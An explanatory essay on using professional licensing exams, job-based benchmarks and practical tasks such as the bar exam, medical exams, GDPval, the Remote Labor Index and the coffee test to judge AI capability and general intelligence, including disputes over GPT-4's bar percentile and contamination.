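| Part | What candidates do | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | Answer 200 multiple-choice questions in seven subjects, such as contracts and evidence | 6 hours | 200 |
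| Multistate Essay Examination | Write answers to six legal problems | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test | Do two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo | 3 hours | 80 |

Each practical task comes with a file of facts and a small library of legal materials. Candidates must rely on this library even where it contradicts the real law they have learned.

Candidates usually don't need a minimum score on each part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. Someone with 265 points passes in Minnesota but fails in New York, where the mark is 266. About one in five candidates fails at the first attempt, according to *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024).

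### How GPT-4 scored 298

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a bar exam score of 298 for GPT-4 and a rank of about the 90th percentile. The score came from Katz and colleagues, a team of two legal scholars and two people from the legal AI company Casetext. The final version of their paper gives 297.

The multiple-choice questions came from an official practice exam of questions from past exams. GPT-4 got 75.7 percent right, compared with 68 percent for the average student and 49.2 percent for ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier chatbot. It did best in contracts (88.1 percent) and worst in civil procedure (61.1 percent). When it ranked the four options for questions in torts, the law of injuries and other civil wrongs, it put the right answer last about 15 percent of the time.

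For the written parts, they used questions from the July 2022 exam. They gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. Two of the four authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, then graded the answers themselves. They compared them with sample answers that state bars publish as "good", and debated each grade. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts, which earned it 70 percent of the points for each:

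157 + (4.2/6 × 120) + (4.2/6 × 80) = 157 + 84 + 56 = 297

Colleagues who checked a selection of answers gave the same or higher grades. But the two authors knew that they were grading GPT-4, and Casetext had a commercial interest in a good result because its new legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4 (LawNext, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again*, 2023).

Katz's university, Illinois Tech, announced the result in a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), as proof that AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". The university based this claim about legal work on an exam score, with no new evidence. To conclude that GPT-4 had general intelligence, one would also have to assume that it had all the other abilities that usually go with legal skill in people.

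### One score and several ranks

The National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles. Katz and colleagues estimated GPT-4's rank from a chart for a recent exam, in a footnote to their draft. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, re-evaluated that estimate in a 2024 paper.

The 90th-percentile figure matches the results of the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so a given score ranks higher among them than among July test-takers. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) gives recent Illinois pass rates of 68 percent for July and 43 percent for February.

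Martínez first replaced the February chart with one for July, which put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile overall and the 48th on the written parts. But about 23 percent of July candidates nationally are also retaking the exam, so he next estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time candidates. Nobody publishes the distribution of their scores. He took their average to be 287.6, worked out the spread from New York's pass rate and assumed a bell curve. His results imply a standard deviation of about 34:

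z = (298 − 287.6) / 34 ≈ 0.31

On Martínez's curve, GPT-4 scores higher than about 62 of every 100 first-time candidates, which puts it at about the 62nd percentile. He then left out everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 only with people who had qualified. About 30 of the 100 score below 270, so GPT-4 scores higher than 32 of the 70 who pass, or about 46 percent. Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his summary and the 45th in his detailed results.

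| Comparison group | Multiple choice | Written parts | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | 95th | 69th | 90th |
| Illinois, July | 86th | 48th | 68th |
| First-time candidates | 79th | 42nd | 62nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 69th | 15th | 45th to 48th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but on Morris and colleagues' performance scale it could be "expert", "competent" or just short of competent, depending on the row. Its rank on the written parts falls furthest in the last row because it scored 140 points on them, close to half of the usual pass mark (135), and most people with lower written scores drop out of that comparison.

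The right comparison group for a percentile depends on the claim it supports. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez favours first-time candidates, or those who passed if the percentile is supposed to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Even successful candidates may not show their full ability, because a score of 350 earns the same licence as 271. Martínez compares them to people who need a seven-minute mile for a military fitness test and see no reason to train for a faster one.

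He also repeated the multiple-choice part. GPT-4 averaged 75.6 percent over 50 runs, almost exactly the original result. It scored 70.9 percent when the prompt only asked it to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when the prompt included sample questions with answers. Those two scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles among July candidates.

Martínez did not regrade the written answers, so his replication did not confirm those 140 points. He objected that the graders had neither the official marking guides nor an examiner's training, and that nobody knows what scores the "good" sample answers received. If trained examiners had given GPT-4 nine points fewer, it would have ranked at about the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written parts and the 52nd overall. It would still have passed in every state that used the exam.

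OpenAI declined to comment on these findings, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024). Katz and Bommarito had already responded to an earlier draft in 2023, telling Reuters they stood by the 90th percentile estimate. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which seemed to have set law students back.

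Discarding high essay scores may have made GPT-4's total conservative, but it doesn't affect which people GPT-4 should be compared with. The pandemic's effect is too small to put 298 at the 90th percentile of first-time candidates. Their average would have to be about 254, which is 33 points below Martínez's figure, and averages don't change that much. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports a national multiple-choice average of 140.7 for July 2026, down 1.7 points in a year.

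The researchers' main conclusion that GPT-4 passed holds in any case. Their total for GPT-4 is 24 points above the highest pass mark, and Martínez agrees that the essay grades would have to be wildly wrong to change the outcome. The percentile has been harder to correct, and Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* still places GPT-4 ahead of 90 percent of test takers.

### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

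The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised two objections in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 essay in AI Snake Oil. The first was that GPT-4 might have seen exam questions in training, a problem known as contamination. The second was that human exams reveal little about a system that solves problems differently from people, which could be true even if every question were new.

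Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of contamination came from programming. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He had found that it solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, but none of ten recent easy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested it on problems from different parts of 2021, and it regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the right contest. GPT-4 had clearly memorized some contest problems, but that is only indirect evidence about the bar exam.

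OpenAI had run its own check by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It found matches for 47 percent of the questions on an AP World History exam, which American secondary-school pupils take, and for none on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy" because it misses copies with different names or numbers. If a copy differed from the original every 40 characters, for example, every 50-character string would contain a difference and the search would find nothing.

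*Caveat Lector* (2024) assumes that GPT-4 may have seen all earlier bar questions and their answers, and finds no record of a contamination check for the bar exam. OpenAI's report does list one, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) points out that nobody outside the company can verify the result.

The dates of the questions are better evidence of whether GPT-4 had memorized them. The written questions come from July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's training data ended, so it is unlikely to have memorized them. The multiple-choice questions were older and could have leaked into the training data. A leak would help explain why GPT-4 ranked much higher on multiple choice than on the written parts, but it may also be easier to recognise a right answer than to write one.

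### Whether new questions would be enough

Keeping a new exam secret until the model takes it prevents contamination, but it does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that memorization is a matter of degree. A model that has read a great many bar questions will have seen something close to almost any new one, so it can answer with shallower reasoning than a person needs. They expected this approach to fail when the model had little to draw on, for example after a new court decision. They also argued that bar exams give too much weight to knowledge of the law, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills.

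Oranje (2023), head of assessment at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, came close to this view in *AI and the Bar Exam*. He was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not achieved a perfect score, reasoning that anyone with access to all the legal expertise in the world should be able to work out the answers.

In *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam* (2025), Barros, Moore and Barros-King tested whether GPT-4 does worse when a question gives it less to go on. They gave it bar questions and a first-year property law exam. GPT-4 did fairly well on the bar questions and badly on the property exam.

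In one property problem, Beth transfers land to Carl, and the deed reserves a driveway across it for Abe, who owns the land next door. Most states do not allow an owner to reserve such a right for a third person. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to discuss the legal issues, it listed general points about rights of way and missed this rule. It missed the rule again when they asked whether Abe's right was valid. When they named the rule, it explained the rule well but still reached the wrong conclusion.

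Barros and colleagues conclude that bar questions suit language models because they contain more hints about which law applies. Clients rarely supply such hints, so GPT-4's bar score was a poor guide to how well it could do a basic part of a lawyer's work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, at least for GPT-4. In preliminary tests in August 2025, however, GPT-5 did well on some of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed.

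Professors at the University of Maryland have given newer models their own final exams and graded them on the same curve as their students. OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B in 2025, and GPT-5.5 earned grades from A+ to B+ on eight exams in 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors say o3 got its lowest grade, in administrative law, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a leading precedent on the powers of government agencies, after the model's training data ended. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of failure, though a model that can search for recent cases might avoid it.

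The professors saw no clear improvement from o3 to GPT-5.5 and suggest that progress may have levelled off, though they acknowledge that the sample is small. The grading curve also stops at A+, so it cannot show improvement on exams where o3 had already earned that grade.

### Results from 2026

Multiple-choice bar questions have become much easier for language models since GPT-4. In *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), the legal AI company Descrybe reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5 and 93.5 percent of 200 such questions correctly. Descrybe sells a competing product, so it had no reason to overstate their scores, but the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

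GPT-4 was weaker at writing, and here too the newer evidence is more favourable to language models. In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then judged answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. They preferred the model's answer in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*).

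*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock Thai bar exam on civil and commercial law. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three new essay questions and model answers before the exam. Forty-two law students and practitioners preparing for the bar wrote their answers by hand. The researchers copied the answers of eight language models into the same kind of booklet and shuffled all the booklets. The examiners did not know that any of the candidates were machines.

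Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, one point below the highest human score. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12. The usual pass mark for three questions is 15, which three of the eight models and 15 of the 42 people reached. The people averaged 12.

Leaked questions cannot explain these scores, so the best models could answer new bar questions about as well as the strongest people who took the exam. The exam had only three questions, compared with forty on the real one, but the models' scores still varied more from question to question than people's did. People averaged between 3.7 and 4.5 points on each question. The models averaged about 5 on two of the questions but only 3 on the other, which required separating the rules for running a partnership from the rules on its debts to outsiders. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 7, 7 and 2. This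 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that models solve problems differently from people, but it does not show that the models' reasoning is shallower.

The examiners sometimes disagreed. On a question about company directors, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, and the marking rules did not cover this case. One examiner gave such an answer 1 point, another gave it 7 and the third gave it 8. Even the six-point gap between the first two scores is far larger than GPT-5.4 Pro's margin over the pass mark. Using language models as graders would have hidden the disagreement. Of 26 models that graded the same answers, 22 gave scores close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently graded like the strict one.

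## From passing a licensing exam to doing the job

States require more than an exam before they let someone practise law or medicine. In *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) write that the requirements usually include an education, supervised experience, and one or more exams. The exam sets a minimum level of competence to protect the public. It doesn't have to test how a candidate talks to a frightened patient, because teachers and supervisors have had years to notice a problem.

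A language model takes a licensing exam without the schooling or supervised practice that human candidates complete, so a pass is weaker evidence of how well it would do the job.

### The steps from a pass to general intelligence

Margolis and colleagues use a framework by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, which divides the argument from an exam to a licence into four claims:

1. Scoring: the examiners ran and marked the exam properly.
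2. Generalization: the candidate would get a similar score on other questions about the same subject.
3. Extrapolation: a candidate who does well on the exam will do well in practice.
4. Use: the score justifies a decision, such as granting a licence.

To conclude that the candidate has general intelligence, one needs a further claim, that whoever can do this job could also learn most others.

Exam boards can support scoring and generalization fairly easily, by standardizing the exam and covering the whole subject. Extrapolation is harder because a board would ideally show that people who pass do the job well and people who fail do it badly, but people who fail a licensing exam never get to practise. Researchers have therefore studied voluntary certificates. Margolis and colleagues report that American internists with a board certificate are five times less likely to face disciplinary action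 than those without one. In another study, internists in the top quarter on their certification exam had 17 percent higher odds of giving diabetes patients the recommended care than those in the bottom quarter. The difference is modest; if low-scoring doctors gave the recommended care to 50 percent of their patients, high-scoring doctors would give it to about 54 percent.

For a machine, scoring works as before, and generalization is reasonable if the questions are new. Extrapolation fails without further evidence, because it relies on abilities that examiners never test. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, points out that no exam rewards a candidate for answering "I don't know", although professionals often need to recognise the limits of their knowledge. He also notes that a program might answer a school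 exam question about what happens to the particles in a melting block of iron, but be unable to say whether one can fold a watermelon. His examples are from before ChatGPT, and chatbots have become much better at such common-sense questions, but licensing exams still don't include them.

Doing a job is also stronger evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a program, because people who have one ability usually have others. Most accountants could have trained as teachers instead, but a program that does accounts may be able to do nothing else.

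Testers can test a model on simulated work even if it failed the exam, and so collect the evidence that licensing boards can't get for people.

### Medical, finance and accounting exams

The best recent medical result comes from Spain, where doctors take an exam called the MIR to compete for specialist training posts. In *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026) gave the exam to several models two days after the government released the questions, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 199 of the 200 questions correctly. A group of 51 doctors who teach exam preparation courses scored 194, and the average candidate scored 131.

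Twenty-four of the questions came with an image, such as an X-ray or an electrocardiogram. GPT-5.2 got all 24 right, but so did the teachers, even when they could not see the images. The text of these questions may contain enough hints for someone who knows the exam well to answer them without the images, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification is a voluntary certificate for investment professionals, with exams at three levels. Patel, Chen and colleagues compiled 980 questions from mock exams for *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025). Because the CFA Institute keeps its pass marks secret (*Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, 2023), they used estimates from earlier work. All six of the newer reasoning models passed all three levels, which the original ChatGPT had failed.

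| Exam | Questions | Human standard | Leading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish MIR, 2026 | 200 | Average candidate: 65.7% | GPT-5.2 99.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 99.0% |
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 2,000 | Pass mark: about 60% | o1 96.5%, GPT-5.1 96.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4% |
| CFA Level I (mock) | 540 | Estimated pass mark: 70%, with 60% in every topic | Gemini 3.0 Pro 97.6%, GPT-5 96.7% |
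| CFA Level II (mock) | 176 | Estimated pass mark: 60%, with 50% in every topic | GPT-5 94.3%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 93.2% |
| CFA Level III (mock) | 264 | Estimated pass mark: 63% | Gemini 3.0 Pro 86%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% |

Half of the Level III questions require written answers. Another language model, o4-mini, graded those answers. Patel and colleagues warn that such graders tend to favour long answers.

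The strongest models made more Level II mistakes in ethics than in any other topic, and got about a fifth of the ethics questions wrong. In one case, an analyst and his supervisor build an investment model in their own time and offer it to their employer, who doesn't need it. They then sell it to another firm and tell the employer. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules by not getting written consent first, but the official answer is that neither had.

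Patel and colleagues conclude that these models already have more expertise than a junior or mid-career analyst needs. This again extrapolates from passing an exam to doing the job, and their study provides no evidence for it because they never asked a model to do an analyst's work.

In *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy*, Gupta, Singhania and colleagues (2025) tested six models on material from the Indian chartered accountancy exams. All six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

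### Whether these exams still separate the best models

Medical multiple-choice exams no longer distinguish between the best models. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) ranks 95 models on questions from the American licensing exam. In April 2026 o1, a model from 2024, was still in first place, ahead of GPT-5.4. The top nine models were within half a percentage point of one another, or about ten questions in 2,000. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports that a specialised medical system got a perfect score on the American exam, which leaves no room to measure improvement.

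This ceiling effect follows from the purpose of the exams. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman explains in *Abilities and skills* that certification tests are most precise around the pass mark, where examiners have to decide who passes. They give little information about which of two successful candidates is more expert. Once every leading model scores far above the pass mark, the exam is too easy to rank them, though it can still identify weak models. Level III of the CFA separates models better than the lower levels do, with the six reasoning models scoring from about 73 to 86 percent.

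Harder questions leave models plenty of room to improve, but they may not show which model is best. The AI company Mercor extended a public set of difficult medical questions with 200 of its own, which combine clinical images with details about the patient. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5 percent on the public set and 64.7 percent on the new one. Gemini 3.7 Flash did better on the public set (83.5 percent) but worse on the new one (62.7 percent). The top four models on the new questions were within 2.6 points of one another, or about five questions, so a longer test would be needed to tell which is best.

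### When members of the public ask for medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomized trial, led by the University of Oxford, that tested extrapolation directly. They recruited 1,298 UK adults in 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache on a night out. The doctors agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

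Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups could consult a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time but chose the right course of action only 56.3 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

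The transcripts show that information was lost both during the conversations and when users gave their final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of the conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users' final answers included a relevant condition less often than the conversations did, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking the right ones. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

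Bean and colleagues compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios with its users' results, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions, where the pass mark is about 60, while fewer than 20 percent of its users gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard.

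A doctor has to get the relevant facts from a patient who doesn't know which ones matter. Medical students practise this under supervision, so a written exam can leave it out. The models had the knowledge that the exam tests, but not enough of this skill to help their users. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that "we cannot rely on standardised tests alone" to judge whether such systems are safe for the public.

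The trial has limits as a test of whether a model could be a doctor. The participants were not ill. No group consulted a human doctor by chat, so nobody knows how much better a doctor would have done under the same conditions. The models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical questions but say it is unclear whether the people using them would do better.

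### When the task comes with full instructions

Models do much better at professional work when someone else has already collected the facts. OpenAI's *GDPval* is a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experts from each industry compare a model's work with a professional's. In the original results, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 percent of the time. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that the best win rate against professionals had reached 70.9 percent by December 2025.

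These results are evidence for extrapolating from exams to jobs, since the models that pass professional exams can also produce much of the paperwork that professionals produce, and often do it better. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how models did on over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. It found steady gains across many tasks at once, and little sign of the sudden jumps on a few tasks at a time that we would expect if models were improving only at the kinds of task companies train them for. The study included only tasks that a model could do in text, so it doesn't show whether gains are as broad in other work.

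GDPval has since become a way of comparing models with one another. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, models receive Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A model's expected share of wins against another depends on the difference between their ratings, d:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, and Muse Wonder Full is second with 1857. A 9-point lead means Claude Opus 5.5 should win about 51 percent of the time. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so the small gap is not a ceiling effect like the one that ended MedQA's usefulness, but the ratings no longer measure how the models compare with a human professional.

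Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on such tests to rise along with models' practical usefulness. They add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could take over a whole profession. An accountant also has to find out what the client wants, chase missing receipts and remember what they agreed months earlier.

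### Using jobs as the test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal. His sample list includes paralegal, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, security guard, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs.

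*What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, presents the employment test as one of several practical definitions of AGI. Nilsson's wording requires only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers use them. The distinction matters because employers may keep human workers for reasons of law, cost or taste.

The employment test avoids narrowness by covering the whole economy. But a thousand specialised machines, each built for one job, could do as well on it as one general machine. This is the "big switch" problem of the IQ-solving programs on a much larger scale. To get evidence of general intelligence, a tester has to require that the same system do all the jobs.

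In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a version for office work, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs work that lasts several days. For example, the candidate might train as a call centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

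Nobody tells the candidate in advance what the work will be. Ng thinks this is better than a fixed set of questions because companies tune their models, at least indirectly, to published tests. The training period also lets the test measure learning, which licensing exams leave out. He hopes the test will counter hype, since companies that claim to be close to AGI usually use a definition that is much easier to meet.

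The main weakness of Ng's proposal is that a single trial shows little. Suppose a system can do 80 percent of the jobs a judge might choose. It would pass one trial four times out of five, but it would pass ten trials on different jobs only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Ten trials would therefore usually reveal that there are jobs it can't do, but each trial takes days and needs a professional for comparison. The outcome also depends on the judge's imagination, as it does in Turing's original test.

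### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than GDPval to testing models on whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 hours each, and are worth over $140,000 in total. Human judges compare the model's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

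The best system completed only 2.5 percent of the projects to that standard when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, all newer models. The record rose from 6 projects to 38 in less than a year, and the scores of these three models are still clearly separated.

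The failures are different from those on exams. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a new stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts but had crudely shaped prongs. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed block without textures.

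A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, which makes grading expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it accepted far too many projects, including 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, almost three times as many as the human judges did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress but not measure how close models are to professional quality.

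A model had a win rate of 70.9 percent on GDPval, while its successors scored 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Both measurements are fair, and they differ because the index's freelance projects include a lot of design, audio and video, and require models to operate professional software. Models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, and they failed at some that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music.

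### What exams still do better

A job can be just as narrow as an exam. "Computer" was once the job title of people who did calculations by hand, and electronic machines took over the whole occupation without having general intelligence. A system that passed Ng's test as a call centre operator might know nothing about contract law, which a bar exam would reveal. Davis adds that new technology often changes how people organise the work, so a machine may replace workers without doing what they did.

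Exams are also much cheaper to run. Martínez could give GPT-4 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam 50 times to see how much its score varied. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each freelance project, so one attempt at all 240 could cost $36,000 before paying the judges. Exams have a fixed answer key and a pass mark, and thousands of people have taken them under the same conditions, whereas two systems that passed Ng's test with different judges might have done work of very different difficulty.

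In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter complains that AI researchers prefer tests that are easy to run, even when the results are a poor guide to real usefulness. In his own field, patient support, models often write things that upset people. A medical exam would not detect this problem, and he has struggled to get backing for a test that would.

In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, Ackerman proposes keeping professional tests but choosing them differently. He prefers them to IQ tests for comparing people with machines, because you can't tell from a high IQ whether a person can do plumbing or medicine. He would look for occupations whose tests combine written questions with a practical demonstration, and adapt a representative sample of them for machines. He would start with single tasks, because jobs vary too much from one worker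 to the next. In the same volume, Hernández-Orallo objects that human tests cannot measure a machine's abilities directly, though testers could reuse parts of them.

One of Ackerman's examples is New York's barber licence, which requires candidates to comb the hair, taper it at the nape and trim the sideburns, top, back and sides. A machine could not pass just by having read about haircuts, and an examiner could set the same tasks for every machine.

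## Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen as a test

In the coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's home with whatever it finds there, whereas a barber takes the practical exam with familiar tools. Most ten-year-olds could make coffee after a little practice. The task was proposed as a test of general intelligence because the robot's makers cannot know in advance what it will find.

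### How a prediction became a test

People usually credit the test to Steve Wozniak, but he originally made a prediction rather than proposing a test. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) cites a PC World interview with him from 19 July 2007. Four days later, Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quoted an English version of what seems to be the same interview, which it traced to the Brazilian magazine IDG Now. Asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, Wozniak replied that each robot would be good at a single task, but that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee".

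He listed difficulties such as walking to a house, opening the door, going the wrong way and turning back, finding the kitchen, and detecting what might be a coffee machine. He thought people need 10 or 20 years to learn all this and that nobody could program it. He gave no rules or pass mark. He wasn't explaining how to recognise AGI, since he also said we would never have artificial intelligence.

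The rules came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where researchers met to draw up a roadmap to AGI. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post from the following week, describes "The Wozniak Test" as the writer's own proposal. The post is unsigned, but the writer was probably the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as Foresight's president in 2009 and 2010, and he was one of Adams's co-authors on the 2012 article, which repeats much of the post word for word.

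Adams and colleagues changed one important phrase in their article. The post calls coffee-making a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body. This Latin phrase, "bridge of asses", is the nickname of an early theorem in Euclid that weak pupils could not get past, so it suggests a hurdle that any such AGI should be able to clear. The article calls the task a "Turing test equivalent", which suggests that passing it is enough to show AGI. But the task was only one of the article's seven scenarios, which also included learning unfamiliar video games and working through a school reading curriculum, and Adams and colleagues treated them all as milestones on the way to human-level AGI.

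Ben Goertzel, who co-organised the workshop, helped spread a shorter version. MIRI quotes his wording from 2012, in which a robot must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee". His version leaves out the householder, the conversation and the ban on physical help. It later appeared in online lists of AGI tests. One list from January 2016 credits Goertzel, while *artificial general intelligence* (2018), a later copy of much the same list, credits Wozniak.

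By then, Wozniak himself had challenged inventors at a Chicago trade show to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee, according to *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (Weber, 2015). That test is much easier than making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, because an inventor would have to prepare for only one kitchen.

### The test step by step

In the full version, the robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or flat. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, and needs to, because it has to make the coffee to the householder's taste. Nobody may physically help it.

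| Step | What the robot may have to deal with | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | The wrong address, nobody at home, a householder who has changed their mind | Conversation, social judgement |
| Find the kitchen | Closed doors, pets, a vague wave towards the corridor | Vision, navigation, understanding gestures, remembering which rooms it has searched |
| Identify the machine | A capsule machine, a French press, or only a kettle and a jar of instant coffee | Recognising objects, general knowledge |
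| Find coffee, water and a mug | Closed cupboards, cocoa in a similar jar | Searching, reading, planning |
| Operate unfamiliar controls | Unexplained symbols, a lid with a hidden catch | Reasoning about cause and effect, dexterity |
| Notice and repair mistakes | An empty water tank, a missing part | Attention, diagnosis, changing a plan |
| Serve the coffee in another room | A full cup, a request for milk ten minutes earlier | Fine control of movement, memory |

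As an example of repair, Adams and colleagues point out that a drip pot still works without its top, but a percolator does not. A robot could work this out by simulating where the water would go, or learn it by watching other pots.

They consider coordinating all these abilities the major advance. In most AI research, someone defines the problem and sets up the equipment beforehand. In a stranger's kitchen, the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

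### Rules that the short version leaves out

The short version of the test doesn't give the number of homes. One success could be luck, and even 20 successes in 20 randomly chosen homes would leave some doubt, because a robot that can make coffee in only 86 percent of homes would manage that about one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Someone other than the robot's makers also has to choose the homes, because the makers might choose homes that all have the same coffee machine.

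The test also has no time limit, so a robot could pass by spending three hours opening every cupboard in order, whereas a guest might guess that the mugs are near the kettle. Testers could set a reasonable limit by timing a few human visitors in the same kitchen. They would also need to limit the householder's help, because someone who answers 50 questions may end up doing most of the thinking.

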